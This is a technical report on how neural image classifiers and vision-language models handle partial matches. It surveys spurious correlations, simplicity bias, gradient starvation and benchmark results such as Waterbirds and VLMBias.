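# How image and sensor classifiers handle inputs that match some diagnostic features but not others

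## What does it mean for an input to match some diagnostic features but not others?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a set of radar readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to tell the classes apart from labelled examples instead of following a rule that someone wrote. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers fit the labels. Anything in the examples that helps predict the label can become part of the learned rule. For a duck, that may be the bill and webbed feet, or it may be the pond in the background.

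A diagnostic feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the class in the training data. Core features are part of what defines the class, such as a bird's body for a bird species. Spurious features, such as the water behind the bird, are correlated with the class in the training data but don't define it. The two kinds usually occur together. A partial match is an input that has some of a class's diagnostic features but lacks or contradicts others, such as a duck on a lawn or a crow over a lake. The classifier's answer then depends on which features it learned to rely on, which the training data often don't determine.

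### From training examples to a confident answer

Standard training minimises average error. Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the answer of a network with weights θ to the input x departs from the true label y. Training on n examples looks for the weights that make

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

as small as possible. The literature calls this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every example counts the same, so a kind of example that makes up one per cent of the data carries one per cent of the weight. The formula also has no term for how the network should reach its answer. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out, a network that learns to sort birds receives images and labels and no information about what defines each type of bird.

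The last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

People usually treat the largest softmax probability as the classifier's confidence. With two classes, this probability depends only on the difference between the logits, and a difference of 3 is enough to give 95%.

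A contradictory feature may lower the classifier's confidence only slightly. Suppose a water background adds 4 to the score difference in favour of "waterbird", while the bird's body adds 1 if it is a waterbird's and subtracts 1 if it is a landbird's. A gull at sea gets a difference of 5 and a confidence of 99.3%. A crow at sea gets 3, and the classifier calls it a waterbird with 95.3% confidence. Softmax also has no output for "neither", so it would divide 100% between waterbird and landbird even for a photograph of a teapot.

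### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which bird and background come apart in known proportions. They took photographs from an existing collection of 200 bird species, cut each bird out along its outline, and pasted it onto a new scene: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set 95% of each kind stand against the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each cell:

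| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right (95.0%) and the other 240 wrong.

This is why researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever of the four cells the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, then a standard image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The test set holds each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds so that the rare cells are large enough to measure, but the reported average weights each cell by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

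After a single pass through the training data, the same network averaged 93.8% accuracy, with a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. These figures are very near the 95% and 0% of the rule that uses only the background. The two versions of the network differ by 3.5 points in average accuracy, and both look serviceable on that measure alone.

Those results are from 2019. Roder and Schweighofer repeated standard training with the same type of network and reached 74.9% in the worst group and 93.6% overall. (Their overall figure weights every test image equally, so it isn't comparable with the 97.3%.) They also tested general-purpose models that were not trained on the dataset. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, scored 31.5% in the worst group. Qwen3-VL, which takes images and text and answers in text, scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background and performed significantly worse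 without that instruction. Some of the general-purpose models' errors may come from sorting species differently rather than from the background, because these models never saw the dataset's own list of waterbirds, which treats a kingfisher as a landbird.

### Four rules that fit the same data

The 240 mismatched images are the only ones in the training set that count against the background rule. *AIM* (2025), which proposes a method for making image classifiers easier to interpret, describes a harsher version of the dataset that leaves them out, so that bird and background always agree. Call the waterbird's body feature A and the water background feature B. There are four possible combinations, and training fills two of them:

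| Body (A) | Water (B) | In training? | Rule "A" | Rule "B" | Rule "both" | Rule "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| no | no | yes | landbird | landbird | landbird | landbird |
| yes | no | no | waterbird | landbird | landbird | waterbird |
| no | yes | no | landbird | waterbird | landbird | waterbird |

All four rules classify the training data perfectly and disagree only on the partial matches in the bottom two rows. Testing on held-out examples, the usual safeguard in machine learning, does not separate the rules. Those examples come from the same source and fall into the same two filled cells, so all four rules score 100% on them too, as they would on any amount of further data of this kind.

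The number of rules that fit the training data perfectly grows quickly with the number of features. If k binary features always agree in training, 2ᵏ − 2 combinations never appear, and a rule can give either answer on each of them without making a training error. Three features therefore allow 64 perfect rules, and five allow more than a billion. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) named the general problem, calling a training process underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The study found that such predictors behaved very differently in use, with examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that give different predictions on inputs from another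 distribution, which is four in the case of the table above.

Which rule does a real network end up with? Roder and Schweighofer trained on the two matching cells only and tested on all four. Overall accuracy was 68.4% and worst-group accuracy 33.4%. On a test set with equal numbers on both backgrounds, the rule "B" would score 50% and 0%, and the rule "A" 100% on both. So the network had learned something about birds, but the background weighed more. (Networks tend to favour whichever feature is simpler to learn, a tendency that researchers call simplicity bias.)

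In the ordinary version of Waterbirds, only the rule "A" fits all 4,795 training images, but a network with millions of weights can fit the 240 exceptions without learning that rule. It can keep the background rule for most images and memorise the exceptions one at a time. That would explain how the 2019 network got every training image right in all four cells, but only 60% of new images in its worst cell.

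### How partial matches arise, and the two errors they cause

Some partial matches happen by chance. A mallard occasionally walks into a wood, and the classifier may be wrong about most such mallards. If these cases are as rare in use as they were in training, average accuracy fairly reflects the errors they cause.

A change of conditions is worse because it alters how common the mismatches are. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, illustrate the extreme case with a pair of two-by-two tables in which the correlation between two attributes is reversed from training to test data. If that happened to Waterbirds, so that 95% of birds stood on the wrong background, the background rule's accuracy would fall from 95% to 5% without any change in the classifier. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations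 in Machine Learning*, describe a real case from a 2018 study, in which a network for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different positions, so its position gave a clue to the hospital and hence to how common pneumonia was there. That clue would not help at a hospital where technicians placed the token differently.

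However the four cells are mixed, a classifier's overall accuracy can't fall below its worst-group accuracy. If its accuracy in cell g is a₍g₎, and new conditions bring a share q₍g₎ of inputs from that cell, its overall accuracy is Σ q₍g₎a₍g₎. This is a weighted average, so it can't be lower than the smallest a₍g₎, which is the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues base their training method on this fact. The guarantee requires the images within each cell to stay the same in kind, and it doesn't cover any cell that the test left out.

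An input can match some of a class's diagnostic features without belonging to any class the classifier was trained on. A swan-shaped pedal boat has a swan's outline and sits on water, but it isn't a bird, so a classifier that can only choose between two kinds of bird can't label it correctly. Inputs from new classes like this are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data.

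The rarity of a failure is no reassurance against deliberate deception, because a person who knows how a classifier fails can trigger that failure every time. A hunter's decoy, for example, is a partial match made on purpose. An attacker can also interfere during training. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data, among the sources of spurious correlations. An attacker might add a small signature to the training photographs of waterbirds, then later add the same signature to any picture they want classified as a waterbird.

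A partial match can lead to two different errors. The classifier may accept an impostor, such as a crow over a lake that it calls a waterbird, or reject an unusual true member, such as the duck on the lawn. With only two classes, a rejected waterbird is also an accepted landbird, so the distinction matters when people care mainly about one class. Of the rules in the table, "both" accepts no impostors but rejects every unusual member, while "either" does the reverse. Someone guarding a door will prefer "both", and someone screening for a disease will prefer "either". The rule "A" avoids both errors if A determines class membership and the classifier can detect it reliably.

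### "Spurious" depends on the purpose

The bird counts as the core feature and the water as spurious only because the chosen task is to classify birds; nothing in the pixels marks them that way. If the task were to classify habitats, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's body the spurious one. The paper therefore defines these terms relative to a task. Relevant features are those used to solve the task in the intended way, a correlation between any other feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The correlation may exist in the world, as with waterbirds and water, or only in the sample, as when one photographer happened to sign all the waterbird pictures.

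This definition is clear enough to work with, and this report uses the terms core and spurious accordingly. But it requires someone to specify which features are relevant, and other researchers have tried to avoid that requirement. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), another survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a spurious correlation can be perfect. The objection seems right for the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, where the background is still spurious even though it always predicts the label in the training data.

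Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) state in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut. They find three lines of work. In the first, a shortcut is a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data and fails when the distribution shifts. In the second, it is a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal, and in the third, it is a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can break. A feature can be a shortcut under one definition but not another. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which correlate because both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so the correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

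Li and colleagues propose a comparative measure of shortcuts. They call a feature core if it takes the same value for two inputs exactly when the inputs have the same label. To test whether the background is a shortcut relative to the bird, they use two sets of image pairs. The first set pairs images of the same kind of bird on different backgrounds, and the second pairs images of different kinds of bird on the same background. For each set, they take the fraction of pairs for which the model gives both images the same answer and subtract the fraction whose true labels are the same. This gives S₁ for the first set and S₂ for the second, and the shortcut bias is (S₂ − S₁)/2. The rule that uses only the background has an S₁ of −1 and an S₂ of +1, so its bias is 1, while the rule that uses only the bird has 0 for all three.

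This works well as a measure for two features that someone has already picked out, but it is a very broad definition of "shortcut". Li and colleagues prove that if a core feature exists, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to that feature, so "shortcut" comes close to meaning whatever causes an error.

Bell and Wang found in a first reading of 65 papers that very few used causal theory or a formal causal definition to say what "spurious" meant. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed to generalise, a human wouldn't use it, or it could do harm. The metal token on the X-ray is spurious in all four senses. It is less clear whether the background of a bird photograph is spurious, since birdwatchers use habitat too, and a classifier that did the same would often be right.

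## Why does a network rely on one feature when several would do?

When several rules fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one the network learns. Almost all networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Gradient descent tends to find simple rules. This simplicity bias is often useful, because a simple rule that fits a lot of data is less likely to rest on accidents of the sample. Several researchers have proposed that this is why networks with millions of weights work on new data at all. But the same bias can leave good evidence unused. For example, a network that has learned to identify waterbirds only by the water in the photograph will be just as confident when the photograph shows a land bird against water.

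### Two features that predict equally well

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which two kinds of feature each predict the label perfectly and differ only in simplicity. They count a feature as simpler if a classifier can use it to separate the classes with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces.

In one synthetic dataset, each example is a list of 50 numbers. The first number lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single cut at zero separates them. Each of the other 49 numbers falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so a classifier needs four cuts to use it. In the image version, each example is a handwritten digit stacked on top of a small photograph. In training, a zero always appears above a car and a one always appears above a truck. The digit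 is the simpler feature, but the photograph is almost enough on its own, since GoogLeNet, an image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when it learned from the photographs alone.

After training, Shah and colleagues randomised one feature at a time. To randomise the digit, they replaced it in each test image with the digit from another image picked at random, so that it no longer carried any information about the label. If a network uses a feature, randomising it hurts performance, and if the network doesn't use it, nothing changes. They report an AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0.5 for guessing between two equally common classes. (Other papers use the same abbreviation for the AUROC, a different measure.)

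| Data | AUC with the simple feature randomised | AUC with the complex features randomised |
|---|---|---|
| One cut against five bands | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five bands against seven bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit against photograph | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The networks used only the simple feature. They could have learned the complex features, because networks trained without the simple one reached 100% accuracy on the synthetic data. They still used only the simple feature when there were as many as 249 complex features, and when trained with other optimisers or with dropout, a common technique against overfitting.

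The output scores also stayed essentially the same when the complex features were random. A partial match, such as a truck under a zero, therefore gets the answer "car" with about the same confidence as a car under a zero.

Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature, so that a classifier using only that feature could be right at most 95% of the time, while each seven-band feature still allowed 100% accuracy. Even after a search over training settings, the networks reached only 94–95% on new data, and the randomisation test showed that they still relied on the noisy feature alone. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs too.

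### A linear example

A classifier doesn't need many layers to favour one of two perfect features. Suppose that every training example of the positive class is the point (1, 0.1) and every example of the negative class is (−1, −0.1). The sign of either number predicts the class perfectly. A linear classifier computes the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and answers "positive" if s is above zero. The weights (1, 0) fit the data, as do (0, 1) and any other pair of positive weights.

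If the weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 0.1), so they stay proportional to (1, 0.1). Weights in this proportion are also the maximum-margin solution, which puts the training points as far as possible on the right side of the boundary for weights of a given length. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) cites a general proof that a linear classifier trained with the usual loss converges to the maximum-margin solution whenever a straight boundary can separate the classes.

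With the weights (1, 0.1), the two inputs of interest score as follows:

- full match (1, 0.1): 1 + 0.01 = 1.01
- partial match (1, −0.1): 1 − 0.01 = 0.99

The partial match keeps 98% of the full score even though its second feature is completely wrong, because that feature is ten times smaller and has a weight ten times smaller, so it contributes a hundred times less. For features of size a and b, the partial match keeps (a² − b²)/(a² + b²) of the score. Measuring the second feature in units ten times finer would make the two features equal in size, and the partial match would then score zero, even though the data would contain the same information.

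Repeating a feature inside a deep network can have the same effect as making it larger. *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a "feature replication hypothesis", in which a network represents simple features many times in its internal layers and the final linear layer adds up the copies. If one feature has 99 copies and another of the same size has one, an input that matches the first but contradicts the second still gets 98% of the full score.

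Morwani and colleagues extend the argument to networks with unlimited width and one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output). They consider data in which only one feature allows a single cut to separate the classes with a wide enough gap. They prove that if training converges and certain technical conditions hold, the network depends on that feature alone, however many complex features also predict the label. This network also maximises a margin, but one measured relative to the size of its weights, and a boundary with several bends needs larger weights. This helps explain why the networks of Shah and colleagues learned boundaries close to the data when a bent boundary would have left more room.

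### Predictivity and availability

"Simple" describes the features in the examples so far only loosely, since it refers to the number of cuts in one case and to size in another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, which depends on such things as its signal strength and how many layers of transformation hide it.

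To vary a feature's predictiveness independently of its signal strength, researchers generated data from two features. The core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The shortcut was right no more often but had a stronger signal. They then compared how much each network relied on the shortcut with how much the statistically best classifier for the same data did. Even the best classifier uses a shortcut to some extent if it carries information, so a network's reliance on one is not enough to prove bias.

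When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If one feature was available enough relative to the other, networks used it as a shortcut even though it was less predictive. In one series of experiments, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the signal strength of the other feature, and the bias toward it grew as the researchers added layers.

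Linear models were relatively unbiased in these experiments, unlike in the example with (1, 0.1), because the two classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. Every choice of weights therefore makes some errors, and one choice is best. Making a feature ten times larger only makes its best weight ten times smaller. In the example, many choices of weights make no errors, and the size of the features determines which one the model learns. Hermann and colleagues also prove that linear networks are unbiased, but in their proof this means that rescaling a feature changes nothing about the learned function except its overall scale. The function's weights still grow with the size of each feature, as in the example.

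For networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, their approximate analysis does find a bias. The difference in the network's sensitivity to the two features has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's signal strength and μ, which rises with its predictivity, is the distance of the class average from the boundary. Only the product of the two counts, so a stronger signal can make up for lower predictivity.

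Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images when they trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network favoured the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In their Waterbirds experiments, the bird indicated the label 99% of the time, and they varied how well the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would for the statistically best classifier. Accuracy rose again when they enlarged the bird, or when they removed patches of the background or its colour. A background that fills most of the picture is therefore a strong candidate for a shortcut, even when the bird predicts the label better.

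A network can also use features that a person would struggle to see, such as the faint traces that a camera or file compression leaves in an image, so availability differs from visibility. Availability is partly tied to predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts in trained networks and found that it rose with their correlation with the label.

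### Gradient starvation

Availability describes which feature a network learns first, but it doesn't explain why a network with plenty of capacity fails to learn the other feature afterwards. One reason is that a feature the network has already learned reduces the gradient available for learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect.

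The usual loss for two classes makes this easy to see. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, one example changes each weight of a linear classifier by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the feature that belongs to the weight. At the start of training, p is about 0.5. Once any feature has produced a score difference of 3 in favour of the correct class, p is 95% and the factor 1 − p has fallen to about a tenth of its first value. At a difference of 5 it is about a seventy-fifth. The factor is the same for every feature in the example, so a feature that hasn't contributed yet gets the same small push as the one that has already done the work. In the linear example, both weights grow together from the first step. In a deep network, a complex feature may take many steps to assemble, and by then there may be little gradient left.

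*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model with two coupled features of unequal strength. It also shows the effect with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line separated the crescents, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When a slight shift of the points opened a narrow straight gap between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard forms of regularisation (techniques meant to prevent overfitting) did not restore the curved boundary.

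The paper's best-known experiment, on Colored MNIST, is weaker evidence than it looks. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a quarter of the images are deliberately mislabelled, so the digit's shape matches the label only 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green, and its colour matches the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the batch, but in only 10% of test images. The standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test. Because colour is the more predictive feature in training, even the statistically best classifier for that data would follow it when colour and shape disagree.

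In a more informative experiment, the researchers interfered with the mechanism by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, which stops the gradient of well-classified examples from vanishing. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The new network had still learned the colour, since it scored only 9.4% on test images with the digits removed, but it was much less certain about the colour, and the shape could outweigh it. However, training accuracy fell to 70.0%, and the researchers chose their settings with access to the test conditions. The result supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that the remedy would work where the test conditions are unknown.

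Starvation isn't always permanent. Li and colleagues tracked both features during training on a version of Colored MNIST and found that the network learned the colour quickly at first, but the digit became dominant later. Random noise in the images strengthened the colour shortcut. Smaller batches weakened it; they base each training step on fewer examples, which makes the steps more erratic. The balance between the features therefore depends on how the network is trained as well as on the data.

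### The description-length account

None of this says how much data it takes before a network gives up a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict it. They treat learning as a problem of compression. Imagine sending the labels of N images to someone who already has the images. One can send a rule p for predicting the labels, followed by whatever further information is needed to correct its predictions. The total length in bits is

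L(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first term is the length of the rule's description, which is fixed. The second is the length of the description of the labels given the rule, which grows with every example. The account predicts that a network will behave like the rule with the smallest total.

In an invented example, a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, so encoding each label takes another 0.286 bits on average. A rule based on the bird's body takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes no errors, so the labels need no further bits. For 1,000 images, the background rule needs fewer bits in total, 386 against 1,000. The totals are equal at about 3,100 images, and at 10,000 the background rule needs 2,964 bits while the body rule still needs 1,000. If the background rule were right only 75% of the time, the totals would be equal at about 1,100 images.

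If the background always predicted the label correctly, the body rule would never gain an advantage, however much data of the same kind was added. This agrees with what Shah and colleagues found in 50,000 training images of digits above photographs. Their noisy feature is harder to explain because it did make errors. The account fits that result only if the errors were too few to outweigh the added complexity of a seven-band rule.

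Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits to which they added a colour and a watermark (a column of black and white pixels at the edge). The task was again to separate low digits from high ones. They estimated the complexity of each rule by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the excess loss until the network had learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

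In the first setting, the digit's shape was always right and the colour was right 75% of the time. Networks relied on the colour when they had few training images and on the shape when they had many. In the second setting, the shape was right at most 85% of the time, and the colour was useless by itself because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. The watermark identified which half an image belonged to, so the watermark and colour together gave the exact label, but networks had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. Networks relied on the shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they switched from this core feature to the watermark and colour, a rule that would fail on images from a new source.

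The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across versions of the task. This is good evidence for the account in a narrow setting. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and the theory compares rules that each use separate features, while the real networks shifted gradually and mixed features near the switch. To predict how features compete, the account also needs a measure of how hard each is to learn alone, which comes from training the same kind of network, so it doesn't explain why one feature is harder to learn than another.

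The second setting also shows that a simple feature need not be spurious. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) proposes suppressing the features a network learns most easily, but acknowledges that the simple feature may be the best one in a given dataset.

### How complete the bias is

Shah and colleagues called the bias extreme, and it was in their data, where the simple feature alone fully predicted the label. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (Du, 2023) instead paired each digit with two kinds of photograph and used the content of the photograph as the label. One digit appeared with cars and cats, the other with dogs and trucks. The digit could narrow four classes to two, but the network needed the photograph to decide between them.

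The trained network used both the digit and the photograph, in that order. When Du tested it on every combination of the two, it classified 99.73% of the images with the digit 1 as "car" or "cat". It labeled 99.00% of the dogs with that digit "cat", and it tended to label the trucks "car". Overall accuracy was 49.24%, because about half of the test images carried the wrong digit for their class. Yet the network distinguished vehicles from animals 96.83% of the time, almost as well as a network trained on photographs alone (98.30%). One would expect this from both gradient starvation and the description-length account, since in both the network learns the complex feature to the extent that the simple one leaves errors.

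A network trained on natural images can rely only partly on a shortcut, even when the shortcut always predicts the right label in training. Roder and Schweighofer's network, for example, learned something about the birds even from Waterbirds images in which every bird matched its background. Bird and background are less cleanly separated than a digit and a photograph, and Shah and colleagues' result is best read as an extreme case.

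A network may still contain a feature that has no effect on its answer. Randomising inputs can't detect such a feature, since it only measures effects on the output. Du retrained just the last layer on data in which the digits were no longer informative, and accuracy rose from 49.24% to 68.12%. Accuracy could hardly have passed 50% if the earlier layers had kept only the difference between vehicles and animals, so they must have kept some finer distinctions that the original network didn't use. They hadn't kept all of them in usable form, because a network trained on the photographs alone reached 87.75%.

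A network can also do the reverse and use a feature well while representing it weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that internal representations were biased towards simpler features even in networks that had learned to compute the complex ones equally well. A feature's prominence inside a network is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's answers depend on it.

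## Which everyday images do models get wrong because the usual features come apart?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers deliberately made two features occur together. Features also occur together without anyone planning it, because of how people collect, take and store pictures. For example, a hospital that sees more cases of a disease may use a different X-ray machine, and photographers tend to use longer lenses for football than for plots of land. A model that has learned such a link can fail on ordinary images where the link doesn't hold, even without an attacker.

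### Medical images

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Many training sets took positive images from one source and negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The networks did very well on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals. Maps of which parts of an image most influenced the answer often highlighted regions outside the lungs, such as the lettering that marks the patient's left or right side.

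This lettering works like the metal token in the pneumonia study. Erasing it would probably not be enough, because a network can also use differences in how hospitals position patients and process images.

Those networks are from 2021. Measuring how far a current diagnostic model depends on such marks requires X-rays from hospitals that supplied none of its training data, or pairs of images that differ only in the mark. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested general-purpose models on a related problem, using medical images edited so that the usual answer was wrong. GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered 31.5% of the questions correctly and gave the usual answer to 66.3%.

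This measures reliance on expectations rather than on hospital or device marks. GPT-5 got only 60.8% of the unedited medical images right, so some of its errors may reflect a lack of medical skill. Still, it gave the usual answer about as often for edited images as for unedited ones, as one would expect if it made little use of the edited part.

### Traces of the camera and the file format

A photograph contains information about how it was taken and stored, much of it invisible to people. The JPEG file format, for example, saves space by discarding fine detail. A quality setting controls how much, and another setting, chroma subsampling, determines whether the file stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Both leave faint patterns in the pixels. If pictures of one class mostly come from websites that compress them the same way, these patterns help a classifier predict the class.

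Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, first measured the association between compression settings and classes in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one), was 0.047 in the standard version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions also differ in size and classes, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the stronger association was the cause.

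The researchers therefore created the association themselves. They combined 11 quality levels with two kinds of chroma subsampling into 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. At p = 0, compression carried no information about the class. At p = 50%, about half of the images in a class shared its setting. At p = 100%, all of them did, so the setting alone narrowed the 1,000 classes to about 45, and a network still needed the content of the picture to choose among them.

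Stojnić and colleagues tested whether a trained network had kept information about compression by training a linear classifier to predict the compression setting from the network's internal features. This test can show that the information is present, but not whether it interferes with recognition. To measure interference, they labelled each test image according to the most similar images in a reference set, under two conditions. Suppose the test image shows a beagle. In the first condition, the reference beagles have the same compression as the test image and all other reference images have a different one. In the second, the other images share the test image's compression and the beagles don't. The measure of interference is the difference in accuracy between the two conditions, which is zero if compression has no influence on the features.

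As p rose, interference increased and the linear classifier read the compression setting more accurately. Recognition of the original test images held up when the association was weak but got worse as it strengthened, while recognition of test images compressed by the same scheme as the training images improved. A developer who tested the network only on images from the training source would therefore mistake its reliance on compression for better recognition.

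The networks also became better at representing properties that the experiment had not tied to the classes, including how much an image had been resized, the make of the camera and the aperture of the lens. They seem to have learned to pick up low-level traces in general. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, compression was easiest to read from the middle layers and harder from the deeper ones. When compression was strongly associated with the classes during training, it remained easy to read through to the deepest layers.

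For camera settings, the researchers used LAION, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. About 40 million images in their version still carried data from the camera. LAION has no classes, so they sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. They drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 (the natural level) or 0.396. They trained networks on these sets in the same way as CLIP, by matching images with captions.

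To measure interference, the researchers tested how well the network could find a picture of the same subject taken with another kind of camera, such as a smartphone instead of a digital camera. They compared its success when the wrong candidates came from the same kind of camera as the query with its success when they came from a different kind. Training on the set with the strongest association consistently produced more interference than training on the set with the natural level, and the set with the weakest association tended to produce less. General recognition was best after training on the weakest-association set. The pattern was less clear for how easily the camera settings could be read from the features. The researchers varied the association by selecting images, so the three sets also differ somewhat in their mix of subjects. This makes the LAION experiment less well controlled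 than the compression experiment.

A ResNet50 trained on the original ImageNet recognised 78.2% of images. The difference between having all the right reference images share the trace and having all the wrong ones share it was 2.7 percentage points for compression, 4.2 for resizing and 3.5 for kind of camera. These effects are modest, and the conditions are close to the worst case. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and turning them grey during training reduced the three differences to 1.4, 1.8 and 1.6 points, but lowered recognition by about one point.

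The same changes to training raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues take such gains as a sign that relying on traces hurts accuracy in new conditions. But training on grey images would probably help with sketches anyway, so less reliance on traces may explain only part of the gain.

Whether a camera trace is spurious depends on the task, as it does for the background of a bird photograph. Networks that were highly sensitive to compression were better at distinguishing AI-generated images from real photographs, where these traces are useful evidence.

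### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

A vision-language model (VLM), such as Qwen3-VL, learns from captions and other text as well as from pictures, so it can output that dogs have four legs without examining any particular dog. A picture of a five-legged dog is a partial match because it fits a normal dog in almost every way except the number of legs.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built VLMBias, a test made of such pictures. They used image generators to add a leg to 91 kinds of animal and to alter the logos of car and shoe brands, for example by giving the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. With ordinary software, they added or removed a star or stripe on flags and a row or column on game boards, and removed or replaced one piece on chessboards. People checked the generated images and rejected unclear ones. The questions were neutral, such as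 "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas earlier tests had often put a misleading statement in the question.

Another task uses optical illusions, some in their well-known form and some altered to reverse the right answer. A further task uses grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours, and the "familiar" answer is the one that would fit the pattern.

The researchers tested five models that were leading at the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On unaltered images of the familiar subjects, all five scored 100%. On the test images, their averages were as follows:

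| Task | Correct | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Parts of logos | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.26% | 93.45% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Odd cell in a grid | 22.44% | 43.45% |
| Mean of the seven tasks | 17.05% | 75.70% |

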